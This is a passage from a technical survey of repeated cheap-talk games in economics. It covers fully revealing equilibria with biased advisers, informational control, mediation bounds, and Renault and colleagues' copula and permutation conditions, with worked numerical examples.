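The punishment is credible in this sense even though, in most pairs, both players would be better off after a refusal if the sender revealed the state at once. In the illustration, a sender with a bias of 0.01 in state 0.2 loses about 0.084 in each period in which the receiver chooses 0.5, but only 0.0001 when the receiver knows the truth. Kivinen and Kuzmics's objection to babbling as a punishment therefore applies here too. If the players could agree to start over, the receiver might refuse the first recommendation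 and still expect the truth.

#### Beliefs within a pair

The receiver's beliefs come from Bayes's rule, with one complication. There is a continuum of pairs, so each exact pair has probability zero, and the odds depend on how the partner function stretches or compresses the types. If f is the density of the prior, the odds after a message from the pair {θ, g(θ)} are

Pr(θ) / Pr(g(θ)) = [f(θ) / f(g(θ))] × 1/|g′(θ)|.

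When a long stretch of low states is paired with a short stretch of high states, there are many low types for each high type, and the odds favour the low type by that ratio. In a g-pair whose partners are a distance D apart, the ratio is D/b − 1.

For states 0.289 and 0.975 with b = 0.01, the ratio is about 68. With a uniform prior, the client would be 98.5% sure that the best share is 0.289. The client would lose about 0.30 over 45 periods by acting on that belief and about 3.9 by following the adviser, and so would refuse to follow. If the two states are equally likely after the message, the client loses 5.3 by refusing and 2.0 by following. The client is willing to follow as long as the probability of 0.289 is below about 81%, which requires the prior density near 0.975 to be at least 16 times the density near 0.289.

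The open set of priors therefore contains unusual beliefs, which put a great deal of weight on types near the top. Golosov and colleagues remark that a receiver who ignored Bayes's rule and gave equal probability to every type still possible would follow the advice under any prior.

#### Hiding the pairs that would make the receiver refuse

The h-pairs present a further difficulty. The closest pair in the example is 0.958 and 0.978. If the client knew from the start that the share was one of these, the total loss from never learning which would be at most 0.0045. The adviser's opening recommendation is 0.895, and following it for nine periods would lose the client about 0.05 if the two shares were equally likely. The client would not follow it under any prior. Golosov and colleagues show that the sender's incentives force this kind of distortion on some pairs in any construction of their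 type.

They solve the problem by making each h-pair open with the same recommendation as some g-pair, for which the truth is worth much more. If the receiver thinks a g-pair is likely enough, it follows the recommendation. The receiver can identify an h-pair once the recommendation switches to v₂, but by then the stretch with large losses is over. A client who has followed 0.900 for nine periods and then hears 0.962 knows that the state is 0.926 or 0.990. If both are equally likely, the client loses about 0.017 more by following until the adviser reveals the truth, and about 0.037 by refusing.

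### Where 1/61 and 1/16 come from

The two bounds on the bias come from the closest g-pair, {θ₁, θ₂}, whose gap D is θ₃e^(−2). The sender needs this gap to be at least 2b, so that the partners will separate. The receiver needs more. If p is the probability of the lower partner, the derivation in the appendix implies that the receiver can be willing to follow only if

p(1 − p) > 4pb/D + 4b²/D².

The left side reflects what the receiver loses by not knowing which partner it faces, and the right side reflects the distortion that keeps the sender honest. If D is less than 8b, no value of p satisfies the condition. If D is exactly 8b, the best case is that the two sides are equal, which happens when p is 1/4.

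The gap shrinks by a factor of e² from the widest g-pair to the closest, so a closest gap of 8b requires θ₃ to be at least 8e²b, or about 59.1b. The top interval adds roughly 1.8b. The range of states has length 1, so b can be at most 1/60.885, which Golosov and colleagues round to 1/61. The same calculation with 2b in place of 8b gives 1/15.67, which they round to 1/16. The bound for the myopic sender was also 1/16 by coincidence, since it came from the spacing within groups of four.

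The receiver's condition does not depend on the horizon. A longer truth phase is more valuable to the receiver, but it also gives the sender more to gain from exaggerating, so the early advice must be proportionally worse. In this construction, a longer relationship therefore cannot make full revelation possible when the bias is 1/40.

The uniform prior also violates the condition, however small the bias. Under that prior p equals 1 − b/D, so the left side is pb/D, which cannot exceed 4pb/D. The exact result for patient players therefore does not cover the prior used in the earlier examples of repeated advice. Another construction might still achieve full revelation under that prior.

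The receiver would lose nothing from early actions if it cared only about a final decision, so its condition would disappear. Golosov and colleagues note that the equilibrium would then work for every prior and every bias below 1/16. Relative patience also matters because the losses from early bad advice depend on how much each player discounts the future.

### When the receiver controls what the sender knows

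Ivanov's mechanism, in which the sender learns the exact state only after truthfully reporting which group the state is in, avoids most of this construction. As Golosov and colleagues observe, the receiver needs no incentives, so the mechanism requires neither the bad early advice nor the bound of 1/61. *Dynamic Informational Control* (Ivanov 2011), an early version, also covers states with several dimensions and requires only that the bias be small relative to the range of states.

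The earlier device relies on a strong assumption about control. Ivanov (2015), in *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk*, acknowledges that it must choose what the sender learns next based on the sender's last report. Informative talk can also break down if the sender already knows privately whether the state is above or below some level. In the simpler procedure of the 2015 paper, the receiver announces a fixed series of tests with falling cutoffs, and each test shows the sender whether the state is above its cutoff. The sender reports each result, and the receiver acts once, at the end.

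A sender who learns that the state is above the current cutoff knows it almost exactly, because the previous test showed that it was below the previous cutoff. Reporting later could only lead to a lower action, which an upwardly biased sender does not want. A sender who learns that the state is below the cutoff still knows little and prefers to wait for better information. If the steps between cutoffs are small, the receiver learns every state above a certain level almost exactly. With a uniform prior that level is 4b, so a bias of b = 0.05 leaves only states below 0.2 in doubt. Ivanov's example is a military that wants larger weapons budgets than Congress does. Congress would order field tests of a weapon at falling temperatures, and the military would report after each one.

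The receiver might want to change the tests midway, but the sender deters this by threatening to babble, revealing nothing more. Ivanov proves that the receiver therefore does not need the power to commit to its tests. For a uniform prior, squared losses and a sufficiently small bias, *Dynamic cheap talk with static informational control* constructs a fully revealing equilibrium in which the receiver controls only the sender's first signal. These results cover the uniform prior that Golosov and colleagues' construction excludes, but they do not apply to an adviser who knows the state from the start.

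### Why a chain of decision makers never learns the truth

In Golosov and colleagues' model, the same receiver suffers from bad advice early on and benefits from the truth later. *Communication and Learning* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2011) studies an organisation in which these are different people. It has an endless sequence of managers, each of whom holds office for one period. The state is fixed at either 0 or 1, and nobody ever observes it. Each manager chooses an action, receives an imperfect signal of the state and sends a message to later managers. Everyone wants all present and future actions to match the state, but each manager bears an extra cost for their own action. A manager who believes the state is 1 with probability x therefore chooses x − β, where β is the bias.

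If the managers all reported their signals honestly, they would eventually become certain of the state. Anderlini and colleagues prove that no equilibrium leads to this certainty, for any bias and any discount factor. This holds whether each message reaches only the next manager or all later ones.

The problem resembles that of neighbouring types in a single meeting. A manager wants its successor to choose a higher action than the successor will, so after a low signal it is tempted to report a high one. Looking one period ahead, it reports honestly only if the two reports would move the successor's belief to points at least 2β apart. Suppose signals are right 70% of the time and β is 0.1, so the points must be at least 0.2 apart. From a belief of 0.5, the two reports lead to 0.3 and 0.7, which are far enough apart for honest reporting. From a belief of 0.95, they lead to about 0.89 and 0.98,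 which are too close. As the organisation becomes more certain, each signal changes its belief less and the manager is more tempted to lie.

Later managers cannot punish the lie severely enough to prevent it. With private messages, a successor could punish it by misleading everyone who comes after, but the successor also cares about their actions and won't do this if the harm to itself would be great. Anderlini and colleagues show that as beliefs approach the truth, the possible punishment shrinks faster than the gain from lying. With public messages, a manager can lie only about its own signal, which limits both the harm from a lie and the punishment available to deter one. Once beliefs pass certain levels, only babbling is possible.

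In their model, the states 0 and 1 are more than 2β apart, so they would form a separable group for a sender who knew which was true. But no manager ever knows, so each can report only a belief, and the relevant beliefs come arbitrarily close together. The managers also cannot use Golosov and colleagues' other tool, because nobody observes past actions, and a manager who will be gone next period cannot be rewarded later with the truth for choosing a bad action today.

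As the discount factor approaches one, managers with private messages can come arbitrarily close to full learning if the bias is small relative to the quality of the signals. If messages are public and the signals are too imprecise, they cannot. Anderlini and colleagues show that adding a mediator restores full learning at any discount factor, provided the bias is not large relative to the quality of the signals. The mediator hears every manager's report and tells each manager only what action to take.

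## What full revelation costs the receiver

In the equilibrium of Golosov and colleagues, the receiver chooses the best action in every period after the sender has told the truth. They warn that even a long relationship does not bring the receiver close to its ideal when the two players are equally patient. The early advice has to get worse in proportion to the length of the truthful phase, or the sender would exaggerate, so the early losses remain significant however many good periods follow.

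If the players instead lengthen every phase in proportion, the early advice gets no worse, but the receiver follows it for the same share of the game, so the average loss per period does not change.

### A floor under the receiver's loss

The sender's incentives alone are enough to calculate how large the loss must be when only the truthful phase grows. The calculation below is not in the paper, and it applies to any fully revealing equilibrium with squared losses and two players who do not discount.

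Suppose the truth comes out after k early periods in a game of T periods. Let ȳ(θ) be the average action over the whole game when the state is θ, and σ²(θ) the variance of the actions around that average. The sender's average loss per period is

W(θ) = σ²(θ) + (ȳ(θ) − θ − b)²,

so the sender cares only about the mean and the variance. As Golosov and colleagues note, such a sender values a sequence of actions exactly as it would value a lottery over them. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, work out what honesty requires when the sender faces lotteries, and their condition carries over.

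It comes from the envelope theorem. In each state, an honest sender is choosing the best of all the sequences on offer. If the state rises slightly, the sender's best choice may shift too, but near an optimum a small shift makes no first-order difference to its loss. Only the direct effect of the higher state remains:

W′(θ) = 2b − 2(ȳ(θ) − θ).

Now let T grow while k stays fixed. If the receiver's average loss in state θ is L, the early actions can pull the mean away from θ by at most √(kL/T). Unless L grows without limit, the mean therefore approaches θ, and W′ approaches 2b. The term (ȳ − θ − b)² settles at b² in every state, so the variance has to supply the whole increase, rising by 2b for each unit of θ. It cannot be negative in state 0, so in state θ it is at least about 2bθ. The receiver's own loss is σ² + (ȳ − θ)², which is now almost all variance. Averaged over the states, the receiver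 loses at least about

2b · E[θ] per period.

Only the early periods can produce this variance, so the early advice becomes absurd. With b = 1/61, a state of 1/2 and ten early periods out of 100,000, the early actions would have to miss the state by about 12, even though all states lie between 0 and 1.

With the same bias and a mean state of 1/2, the floor on the receiver's loss under full revelation is about 0.016 per period. Under a uniform prior, the best partition in a single meeting has six intervals, and the receiver loses about 0.0055 per period by continuing to act on it. The receiver therefore loses about three times as much from learning the exact truth as from one vague report at the start. The ratio is similar for any small bias, because the loss from the partition is roughly b/3 and the floor at a mean of 1/2 is b. Babbling is far worse than either, with a loss of 0.083 per period.

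These figures compare only magnitudes. There may be no single prior under which both hold, because the construction behind Theorem 1 fails under the uniform prior. The floor holds under any prior that allows full revelation with a short early phase, but the best partition changes with the prior.

### What a mediator or a binding rule would achieve

Goltsman and colleagues calculate the receiver's lowest possible loss in a single decision under two other arrangements, assuming a uniform prior and squared losses. One is mediation, in which a neutral third party hears the sender's report and recommends an action that the receiver is free to reject. The receiver's loss is then at least b(1 − b)/3, and some mediation rule attains this bound for biases up to 1/2. As a check, the best one-shot partition at b = 1/8 has two intervals and a loss of exactly 7/192, which equals the bound.

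Under arbitration, the recommendation binds the receiver, who has in effect committed to a decision rule. The receiver's best rule gives the sender its favourite action, θ + b, up to a cap of 1 − b. The receiver loses b² in every state below 1 − 2b. Averaged over all states, the loss is b² − 4b³/3 for biases up to 1/2.

| Arrangement, with b = 1/61 | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.0833 |
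| Truth for nearly the whole game, mean state 1/2 | at least about 0.016 |
| Best one-shot partition | 0.00545 |
| Best mediation | 0.00537 |
| Receiver commits to a decision rule | 0.00026 |

A mediator adds very little at this bias. In one optimal rule the mediator reports intervals, but about once in 3,600 times it recommends the action b regardless of what the sender said. This noise makes misreading the lowest advice slightly less attractive and lets the first interval widen. For biases up to 1/8 the receiver does not need the mediator, because two rounds of direct talk reach the same bound.

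If the players are equally patient, the two bounds also limit what repetition can achieve under the uniform prior. When the receiver always takes the best action given its beliefs, as in the equilibria without threats, picking a period at random turns the repeated game into a mediation rule, so the average loss per period cannot fall below b(1 − b)/3. At b = 1/12, the two-period equilibrium with three intervals comes close, with a total loss of 0.0520 over the two periods against a lower bound of 0.0509. If the sender can threaten to babble, the receiver may take actions that are not the best given its current beliefs, and only the arbitration bound still applies.

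By giving way to the adviser on the action, the receiver could gain the difference between 0.00537 and 0.00026. Goltsman and colleagues explain why a committed receiver should not try to correct for the bias. If it lowers the action by a small δ on the lowest states, it gains about 2bδ in each of them. But those types would then want to claim a higher state, so the rule must make higher reports riskier, with a variance that rises by 2δ per unit of θ. Every type above that range must bear at least the variance reached at its end, or the types below would imitate it. For b up to 1/2, the loss from the extra variance exceeds the gain from the better average action. Setting δ = b, so that the average action equals the state, makes the variance rise by 2b per unit of θ, as in the long repeated game.

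A committed receiver could even learn the exact state at a modest loss. It would promise to choose θ + b/s during the first share s of the game and θ from then on. The average action is θ + b, which is every type's ideal, and the variance is the same for all types, so no type gains by lying. The receiver loses b²/s per period on average, or 0.0027 if s is one tenth and b is 1/61. Without commitment the promise is not credible, because the receiver already learns the state from the first message.

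The adviser must therefore send the same messages for a while in states that are far apart, so advice that suits one of those states is bad in another. In the example with b = 0.01, the adviser gives the same ten periods of bad advice whether the best share of stocks is 0.289 or 0.975. Over all 45 periods, the client loses an average of 0.088 per period if the best share is 0.289 and 0.0013 if it is 0.975. If the two are equally likely, the average is 0.045. With a uniform prior, a one-shot partition at this bias has seven intervals, and the client loses 0.0033 on average and at most 0.017 in any state.

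The equilibrium requires only that the client be better off learning the truth than never learning it. The client might do better still in an equilibrium in which the adviser reveals less. Golosov and colleagues say that the welfare properties are difficult to calculate and "in some cases, not very appealing".

The receiver's loss is different when the players can observe past states and so detect lies, as in the game that Kivinen and Kuzmics study. In the receiver's best outcome among those that survive renegotiation, the sender is honest and the receiver chooses a compromise between their two ideals that at least slightly favours the receiver. With squared losses, the receiver loses less than b²/4 per period from a compromise nearer its own ideal, which is under 0.00007 at b = 1/61. A more dispersed prior lowers the receiver's payoff in this equilibrium and raises the sender's.

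### An impatient sender and a patient receiver

The lower bound of 2b · E[θ] depends on both players giving each period the same weight. If the sender discounts the future more heavily than the receiver, early actions matter a great deal to the sender but little to the receiver's total payoff, so the receiver can induce full revelation at a small loss.

Golosov and colleagues prove two such results in continuous time, where recommendations may change at any moment. A player with *discount rate* r gives a payoff t years from now the weight e^(−rt), so a higher rate means less patience. Their Proposition 4 shows that, for any bias and prior that Theorem 1 covers, a fully revealing equilibrium exists for every horizon and every positive sender's rate, as long as the receiver is at least as patient as the sender.

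The proof keeps all the recommendations and changes only their timing. Each phase lasts long enough that its discounted length for the sender equals the original length times a constant. The sender's payoff from every possible sequence shrinks by the same factor, so its incentive to be honest is unchanged. If the receiver discounts at the same rate, its incentive to follow the advice is unchanged too. A more patient receiver has a stronger incentive to follow the advice, because it puts less weight on the early phases and more on learning the truth.

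In the example with b = 0.01, suppose the adviser discounts at 10% a year and the relationship is very long. By the formulas in the proof, an adviser whose state is 0.289 or 0.975 reveals it after about 2.5 years, and one whose state is 0.926 or 0.990 reveals it after about 8.4 years. Extending the relationship further barely changes these times.

The client's loss then depends on how patient the client is relative to the adviser. In state 0.289, the loss averages 0.088 if both discount at the same rate, the same as in the undiscounted game. It falls to about 0.010 if the client's rate is a tenth of the adviser's, and to about 0.001 if it is a hundredth. These averages use the client's discounting and assume a horizon that is long for the client as well as the adviser.

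Theorem 2 assumes that the sender's discount rate is bounded away from zero, the bias is below 1/16, and the prior's density is bounded away from zero and infinity. A fully revealing equilibrium then exists if the horizon is long enough and the receiver's discount rate is low enough. The receiver's average loss goes to zero as the horizon grows and the receiver's discount rate goes to zero.

The uniform prior, which the construction for two patient players excludes, satisfies these conditions, as do nearly all other priors. Because the sender is impatient, the receiver learns the truth by a date that stays finite however long the game lasts, so the losses from following bad advice until then are also finite. A receiver who refuses the advice remains unsure between distant types, each with positive probability, and so loses at least some fixed amount in every period until the end. A patient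 enough receiver therefore prefers to follow the advice. The sender must still have squared losses, but the receiver need not. Only the sender's incentives now limit the bias, so the bound is 1/16 instead of 1/61.

The order in which the players become patient matters, because the receiver's patience helps only to the extent that the sender does not share it. If the sender's discount rate also falls towards zero, the dates of revelation move later. In a very long game, halving both rates doubles the waiting time and leaves the receiver's average loss unchanged.

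Golosov and colleagues suggest that their scheme may provide one more reason to hire consultants instead of permanent advisers. A consultant who cares about the client's decisions only during a short engagement has little to gain from distorting later ones. The myopic sender is the extreme case. But a short contract is not enough, because an adviser who collects commission for as long as the client holds a fund still cares about decisions made after the contract ends. The consultant's financial interest has to be short-lived, and the consultant must still be there to disclose the state.

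Golosov and colleagues also do not expect anyone to use these equilibria as they stand. They call the equilibria "admittedly complex" and do not suggest that they resemble any existing way of giving advice. They wanted to find out whether a decision maker could design questions and incentives that would get a biased expert to reveal the precise truth. They give an explicit construction only for senders with squared losses. Other preferences might require larger groups of types that separate gradually over longer sequences of actions.

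They also suggest in a footnote how the construction might extend to a state that changes slowly. The expert would observe the state only at intervals, and the players would go through the whole equilibrium between observations. If the state rarely changed in between, the decision maker would know it most of the time. But with equally patient players, each new observation would bring another round of bad advice, so the average loss would still not vanish.

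## Which payoffs patient players can reach when the state keeps changing

When the state can change every period, the receiver can discourage lies without rounds of bad advice. In the equilibria that Renault and colleagues construct, the receiver does this by limiting how often the sender can make each report.

Each period, the sender observes the current state and reports a state, truthfully or not. The receiver then chooses an action, which the sender sees. Each player's payoff in a period depends only on that period's state and action, and the receiver never observes its payoffs. The receiver has finitely many actions, and both players have the same discount factor δ. The first state is drawn from the invariant distribution, so before hearing any reports the receiver holds the same belief about every period. Renault and colleagues also exclude chains that return to a state only at fixed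 intervals, because information about such a chain would never go completely out of date.

### An example with two states

Their first example has two states, L and R, which are equally likely in every period whatever happened before. The receiver chooses l or r. Each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's, and c is between 1 and 2.

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| State L | c, 2 | 2, 1 |
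| State R | 1, −1 | 2, 1 |

The receiver wants to play l in state L and r in state R. The sender always prefers r, but l lowers its payoff less in state L (by 2 − c) than in state R (by 1).

In a single meeting the sender cannot tell the receiver anything useful. The receiver will play l only if it thinks L has a probability of at least 2/3. That probability starts at 1/2, so at least one message must leave it at 1/2 or lower, and the receiver plays r after that message. The sender would send that message in both states, so the receiver always plays r. The sender gets 2 and the receiver gets 1.

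If the sender instead reported every state truthfully and the receiver acted on the reports, the sender would get (2 + c)/2 on average and the receiver 3/2. Renault and colleagues show that patient players can come as close to these payoffs as they like. Suppose the receiver insists on playing l in half of all periods and r in the other half, and uses the reports to choose which periods get l. Because the number of l periods is fixed, the sender can influence only when they occur. Both players would rather have l in state L than in state R, so the sender reports truthfully.

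The smallest version of this arrangement uses blocks of two periods. In odd periods the sender reports the state, and the receiver plays l after L and r after R. In even periods the sender reveals nothing, and the receiver plays the action it did not play in the previous period. If the receiver ever deviates, both players babble from then on.

If c = 1.5 and the state in an odd period is L, an honest sender gets 1.5 now and 2 in the next period. If it reports R instead, it gets 2 now, but in the next period the receiver plays l without knowing the state, which gives the sender 1.25 on average. The lie gains 0.5 now and loses 0.75 in the next period, so the sender is honest if 0.75δ > 0.5, or δ > 2/3. In state R, a lie would lose 1 now and gain only 0.75 in the next period. For other values of c, the sender's condition is δ > (4 − 2c)/(3 − c).

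Renault and colleagues give only this condition because they assume the receiver expects at least its babbling payoff of 1 in every period. That is not true in an even period when the receiver has to play l. The state is then equally likely to be L or R, and the receiver expects 1/2 from l but could get 1 from r. It plays l only for the sake of later reports, with which it averages 3/2 in odd periods and 3/4 in even periods. This is at least as good as babbling only if δ² + 2δ ≥ 2, so δ must be at least √3 − 1, or about 0.73. When c is 1.5, the receiver therefore has to be more patient than the sender, and the equilibrium needs a discount factor of at least about 0.73 instead of 0.67.

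Very patient players get about 1.69 and 1.13 from this equilibrium, because half of all periods pass without useful advice. Longer blocks waste a smaller share of periods. In a block of 2N periods, the sender has a quota of N reports for each state. The receiver follows the reports until one quota is used up, then plays the action for the other state until the block ends. With truthful reports, chance runs of one state exhaust a quota with 8 periods left on average in a block of 100, and with 25 left in a block of 1,000. For c = 1.5, the average payoffs are 1.74 and 1.44 in the shorter block and 1.747 and 1.481 in the longer one, compared with the limit of 1.75 and 1.5.

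Given these quotas, the sender gains nothing by exaggerating. If it reported R every time, it would get 2 in the first half of the block, but the receiver would play l throughout the second half whatever the state, so the sender would average 1.625. The receiver would lose by playing l for so long without knowing the state, but it would do so because otherwise the sender would babble in all later blocks.

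A sender who discounts the future may still prefer to misreport sometimes. If L has come up so often that its quota will almost certainly run out early, reporting R in state L postpones a loss. Renault and colleagues therefore have the sender play its best reply to the quotas instead of requiring perfect honesty. They prove that, with high probability, this best reply is truthful in most periods if the players are patient enough relative to the length of the block.

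In the limit the sender gets 1.75, which is less than the 2 it gets from babbling. Repetition therefore allows an equilibrium that is worse for the sender than any in the single meeting. The receiver always gets at least its babbling payoff, because it can ignore the reports.

### Copulas and the two conditions

Renault and colleagues describe every payoff that patient players can reach by comparing truthful reporting with all the ways of lying that leave the frequencies of the reports unchanged. Let m(s) be the long-run frequency of state s. A *copula* is a table μ(s, a) that gives the share of periods in which the true state is s and the report is a, where both the true states and the reports have frequencies m. Truthful reporting is the copula μ₀, in which the report always matches the state.

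Suppose 75% of quarters are good for stocks and 25% are bad, and an adviser wants to call every bad quarter good. To keep bad reports at 25%, the adviser must call a third of the good quarters bad. This strategy produces a copula, and so does ignoring the market and saying "good" at random 75% of the time.

The other ingredient is a *stationary rule* y, which gives the receiver's action, or a lottery over actions, after each report. If uⁱ(s, y(a)) is player i's expected payoff in state s after report a, with the sender as player 1 and the receiver as player 2, then player i's average payoff is

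Uⁱ(μ, y) = Σ μ(s, a) uⁱ(s, y(a)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of a state and a report. The payoff set contains every pair of payoffs (U¹(μ₀, y), U²(μ₀, y)) for which the rule y satisfies two conditions.

**C1:** U¹(μ₀, y) ≥ U¹(μ, y) for every copula μ.

**C2:** U²(μ₀, y) ≥ v², where v² is the receiver's babbling payoff, the most it can get from a single action when it knows only the long-run frequencies.

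C1 means that the sender cannot gain from any pattern of lies that keeps each report as frequent as it would be under truth-telling. C2 means that the receiver does at least as well as it would by ignoring the sender. No separate condition protects the sender from low payoffs. But random reporting is one of the copulas, so C1 guarantees the sender at least what it would get if the receiver's actions had the same frequencies but were unrelated to the state.

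Renault and colleagues prove that patient players can come arbitrarily close to every payoff pair in this set. They use sequential equilibria, which are perfect Bayesian equilibria with a further restriction on beliefs after unexpected moves. The theorem assumes that the players observe a public lottery each period and that at least one rule satisfies both conditions strictly, except where truth is compared with itself. Under a restriction on how the state moves, no equilibrium gives payoffs outside the set at any discount factor.

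Both conditions can assume truthful reports, even though senders in equilibrium often say less than they know, because the receiver can choose not to use the extra information. If a sender would have sent the same message in two states, a truthful sender can report them separately and the receiver can respond to both reports in the same way. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove a similar result for their model, where any feasible payoffs in a single period can arise from a truthful sender and a suitable response by the receiver. In the two-period blocks above, the sender is silent half the time, and the receiver plays l in 75% of the periods with state L and 25% of those with state R. Average payoffs would be the same if the sender always reported truthfully and the receiver played l with probability 75% after a report of L and 25% after a report of R.

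For the two-state example, the conditions are easy to solve. Let p be the probability that the receiver plays l after the report L, and q the probability that it does so after R. C1 reduces to p ≥ q and C2 to p ≥ 2q, so any rule that the receiver accepts also keeps the sender honest. With c = 1.5, the payoff set is a triangle with three corners:

- (2, 1), which is babbling;
- (1.75, 1.5), where the receiver always acts on the truth;
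- (1.5, 1), where the receiver plays l after every report of L and after half of the reports of R.

All of these give the sender 2 or less, so in this example repetition can only hurt the sender.

That changes if L is more common. Suppose the state is L in 75% of periods and the payoffs stay the same. An uninformed receiver now plays l, so babbling gives the sender only 1.375 and the receiver 1.25. If the receiver always acts on truthful reports, both players gain: the sender gets 1.625 and the receiver 1.75. The sender's best outcome is 1.875, which leaves the receiver at 1.25 again. To reach it, the receiver plays r after every report of R and after two thirds of the reports of L, even though it knows l would give it a higher payoff in those periods.

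These figures do not depend on whether successive states are independent. In the earlier market example, good quarters tend to follow good ones and make up 75% of the total in the long run. If L stands for a good quarter, the payoff set is the one just described. With persistent states, the players may need to be more patient to get close to it.

### The permutation test

C1 compares the truth with infinitely many copulas, but Renault and colleagues show that a finite list of comparisons is enough. A *permutation* φ of the states is a relabelling that uses each state exactly once. C1 holds if and only if

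Σ u¹(s, y(s)) ≥ Σ u¹(s, y(φ(s)))

for every permutation φ, with both sums running over the states. The left side adds up the sender's payoffs from reporting each state truthfully, and the right side adds up its payoffs from reporting φ(s) whenever the state is s. With three states there are only five relabellings to check.

The frequencies m(s) appear in C1 but not in this test. With two states, the sender must report L as R exactly as often as it reports R as L. If it does each in 1% of all periods, its average payoff changes by 0.01 × (the gain in state L + the gain in state R). The two gains get equal weight even if one state is nine times as common as the other. The frequencies therefore limit how much the sender can lie, but they don't affect whether lying raises its average payoff. With more states, the sender can also lie in cycles, for example by reporting s₁ as s₂, s₂ as s₃ and s₃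 as s₁, with each lie equally common. Every pattern of lies that keeps the reported frequencies equal to m(s) is a combination of such swaps and cycles. The frequencies still affect C2 and the payoffs themselves, which is why the triangle moved when L became more common.

In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) derive the same kind of test in a model without repetition. The audience sees the overall distribution of the sender's messages but not how the sender produced them, as when a university publishes its grade distribution. Lin and Liu call a disclosure policy credible if the sender cannot gain by changing which cases receive which messages while keeping that distribution fixed. They show that this is equivalent to *cyclical monotonicity*, meaning that the sender's total payoff cannot rise if the actions taken in any set of cases are reshuffled among those cases.

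Two of their examples give opposite results on the test. In the first, 30% of used cars are of high quality. The seller gets 2 from selling any car, 1 from keeping a good one and 0 from keeping a bad one. The buyer gains 1 from buying a good car and loses 1 on a bad one. If the seller is truthful and the buyer buys only good cars, the seller's payoffs in the two states add up to 2 + 0 = 2. If the seller swapped the reports, the seller would sell the bad car and keep the good one, for a total of 2 + 1 = 3, so truthful reporting fails the test.

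The two conditions imply that repetition does not help at all with a long series of such cars. C1 requires the buyer to buy at least as often after "low" as after "high". C2 requires the buyer to buy at least 7/3 times as often after "high" as after "low", since otherwise the losses on bad cars would exceed the gains on good ones. The buyer can satisfy both only by never buying, so the seller gets no more than from babbling, however patient the two are.

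In the second example, a school reports on students, 30% of whom have high ability. An employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one. The school gets 2 from placing a strong student, 1 from placing a weak one and nothing from a student who isn't hired. Truthful reports give the school a total of 2 and swapped reports give it 1, so the example passes the test. It passes because the school, like the employer, gains more from a hire when the student is strong, whereas the car seller is more eager to sell when the car is bad.

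### What the test implies for a biased adviser

The test can also be applied to the adviser who always wants the client to hold b more in stocks than is best. The following calculation is not in any of the papers. Suppose the best share changes from quarter to quarter among finitely many values, both players have squared losses, and the client does exactly what the adviser reports. An adviser who reports φ(s) in state s has a total loss of

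Σ (φ(s) − s − b)² = Σ (φ(s) − s)² + nb²,

where n is the number of states. The term in b that would reward exaggeration, −2b Σ (φ(s) − s), is zero, because the reports φ(s) are the same numbers as the states in a different order. Honesty costs the adviser nb² and any relabelling costs more.

For example, suppose the bias is 0.08 and the best share is 50% in one quarter and 60% in another. An honest adviser loses 0.0064 in each quarter, or 0.0128 in total. If the adviser swaps the two reports, the loss in the first quarter falls to 0.0004, because the client holds 60% and the adviser wants 58%. But in the second quarter the client holds 50% and the adviser wants 68%, so the loss rises to 0.0324 and the total to 0.0328.

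Patient players can therefore get arbitrarily close to the client's ideal outcome however large the bias, even when it is 1/4 or more, which can rule out all useful advice in a single meeting. The client also does far better than when an equally patient adviser fully reveals a fixed state, and the adviser gains too.

Even if the bias varies with the state, truthful reports pass the test as long as the adviser's ideal share never falls when the client's ideal share rises. For example, the adviser may want 70% when the client's ideal share is 50% and 71% when it is 60%. But an adviser who wants 70% in the first case and 65% in the second would gain by swapping the reports.

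These calculations use a finite list of states because Renault and colleagues' theorems are stated for one. When states are independent across periods, *On the value of repetition for communication games* (Meng, 2021) characterises the payoffs players can reach in the patient limit with general sets of states and actions. It also studies how quickly payoffs approach that limit as the discount factor rises.

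### Three states, and why the truth is not enough

In another of Renault and colleagues' examples, the receiver cannot get its ideal payoff even though the sender reports truthfully. There are three states, and the receiver has three actions. In every period the state moves to one of the other two with equal probability, so each state occurs a third of the time. Each cell again gives the sender's payoff first.

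| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| s₁ | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| s₂ | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Both players want L in state s₀. In s₁ the sender wants M and the receiver wants R, and in s₂ the sender wants R and the receiver wants M. If any combination of actions in the three states were possible, the average payoffs, with the sender's listed first, could be any point in the polygon with corners (0, 0), (0, 2/3), (1/3, 1), (1, 1/3) and (2/3, 0). The receiver's ideal is (1/3, 1), which it gets by playing L in s₀, R in s₁ and M in s₂. The sender's ideal is (1, 1/3).

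Without information, every action gives the receiver 1/3, so C2 requires the receiver's payoff to be at least 1/3. For C1, suppose the sender swaps its reports of s₁ and s₂ and reports s₀ truthfully. The receiver then plays in s₁ what it would have played in s₂, and vice versa. Because the players' payoffs in these two states mirror each other, the swap gives the sender what the receiver would have had under truthful reports. The sender refrains from the swap only if its own truthful payoff is at least as high as the receiver's. The two players' payoffs add up to at most 2 in s₀ and at most 1 in each of the other states, so their averages add up to at most 4/3.

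These three limits leave a triangle with corners at (1/3, 1/3), (2/3, 2/3) and (1, 1/3). All three corners belong to the payoff set:

| Payoffs | Receiver's rule after truthful reports |
|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3) | the same action every time |
| (2/3, 2/3) | L after s₀, and a fair coin toss between M and R after s₁ or s₂ |
| (1, 1/3) | L after s₀, M after s₁ and R after s₂ |

None of these rules gives the sender a reason to relabel the states. Under the first, the reports have no effect. Under the second, swapping s₁ and s₂ makes no difference, and any other relabelling makes the sender lose the payoff from L in state s₀. Under the third, the sender already gets its favourite action every time. Since payoffs are averages, mixing the rules gives every payoff pair in between. For example, if the receiver plays L after s₀ and the sender's favourite action three times out of four after the other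 reports, the receiver gets 1/2 and the sender gets 5/6.

The receiver's ideal payoff of 1 is feasible but lies outside the triangle. To get it, the receiver would have to play R whenever it heard s₁ and M whenever it heard s₂. The sender would then swap the two reports and get its own ideal payoff, while the receiver would get 1/3. The receiver could not detect the swap from the frequency or order of the reports, because the two states are equally common and swapped reports move from state to state with the same probabilities as honest ones.

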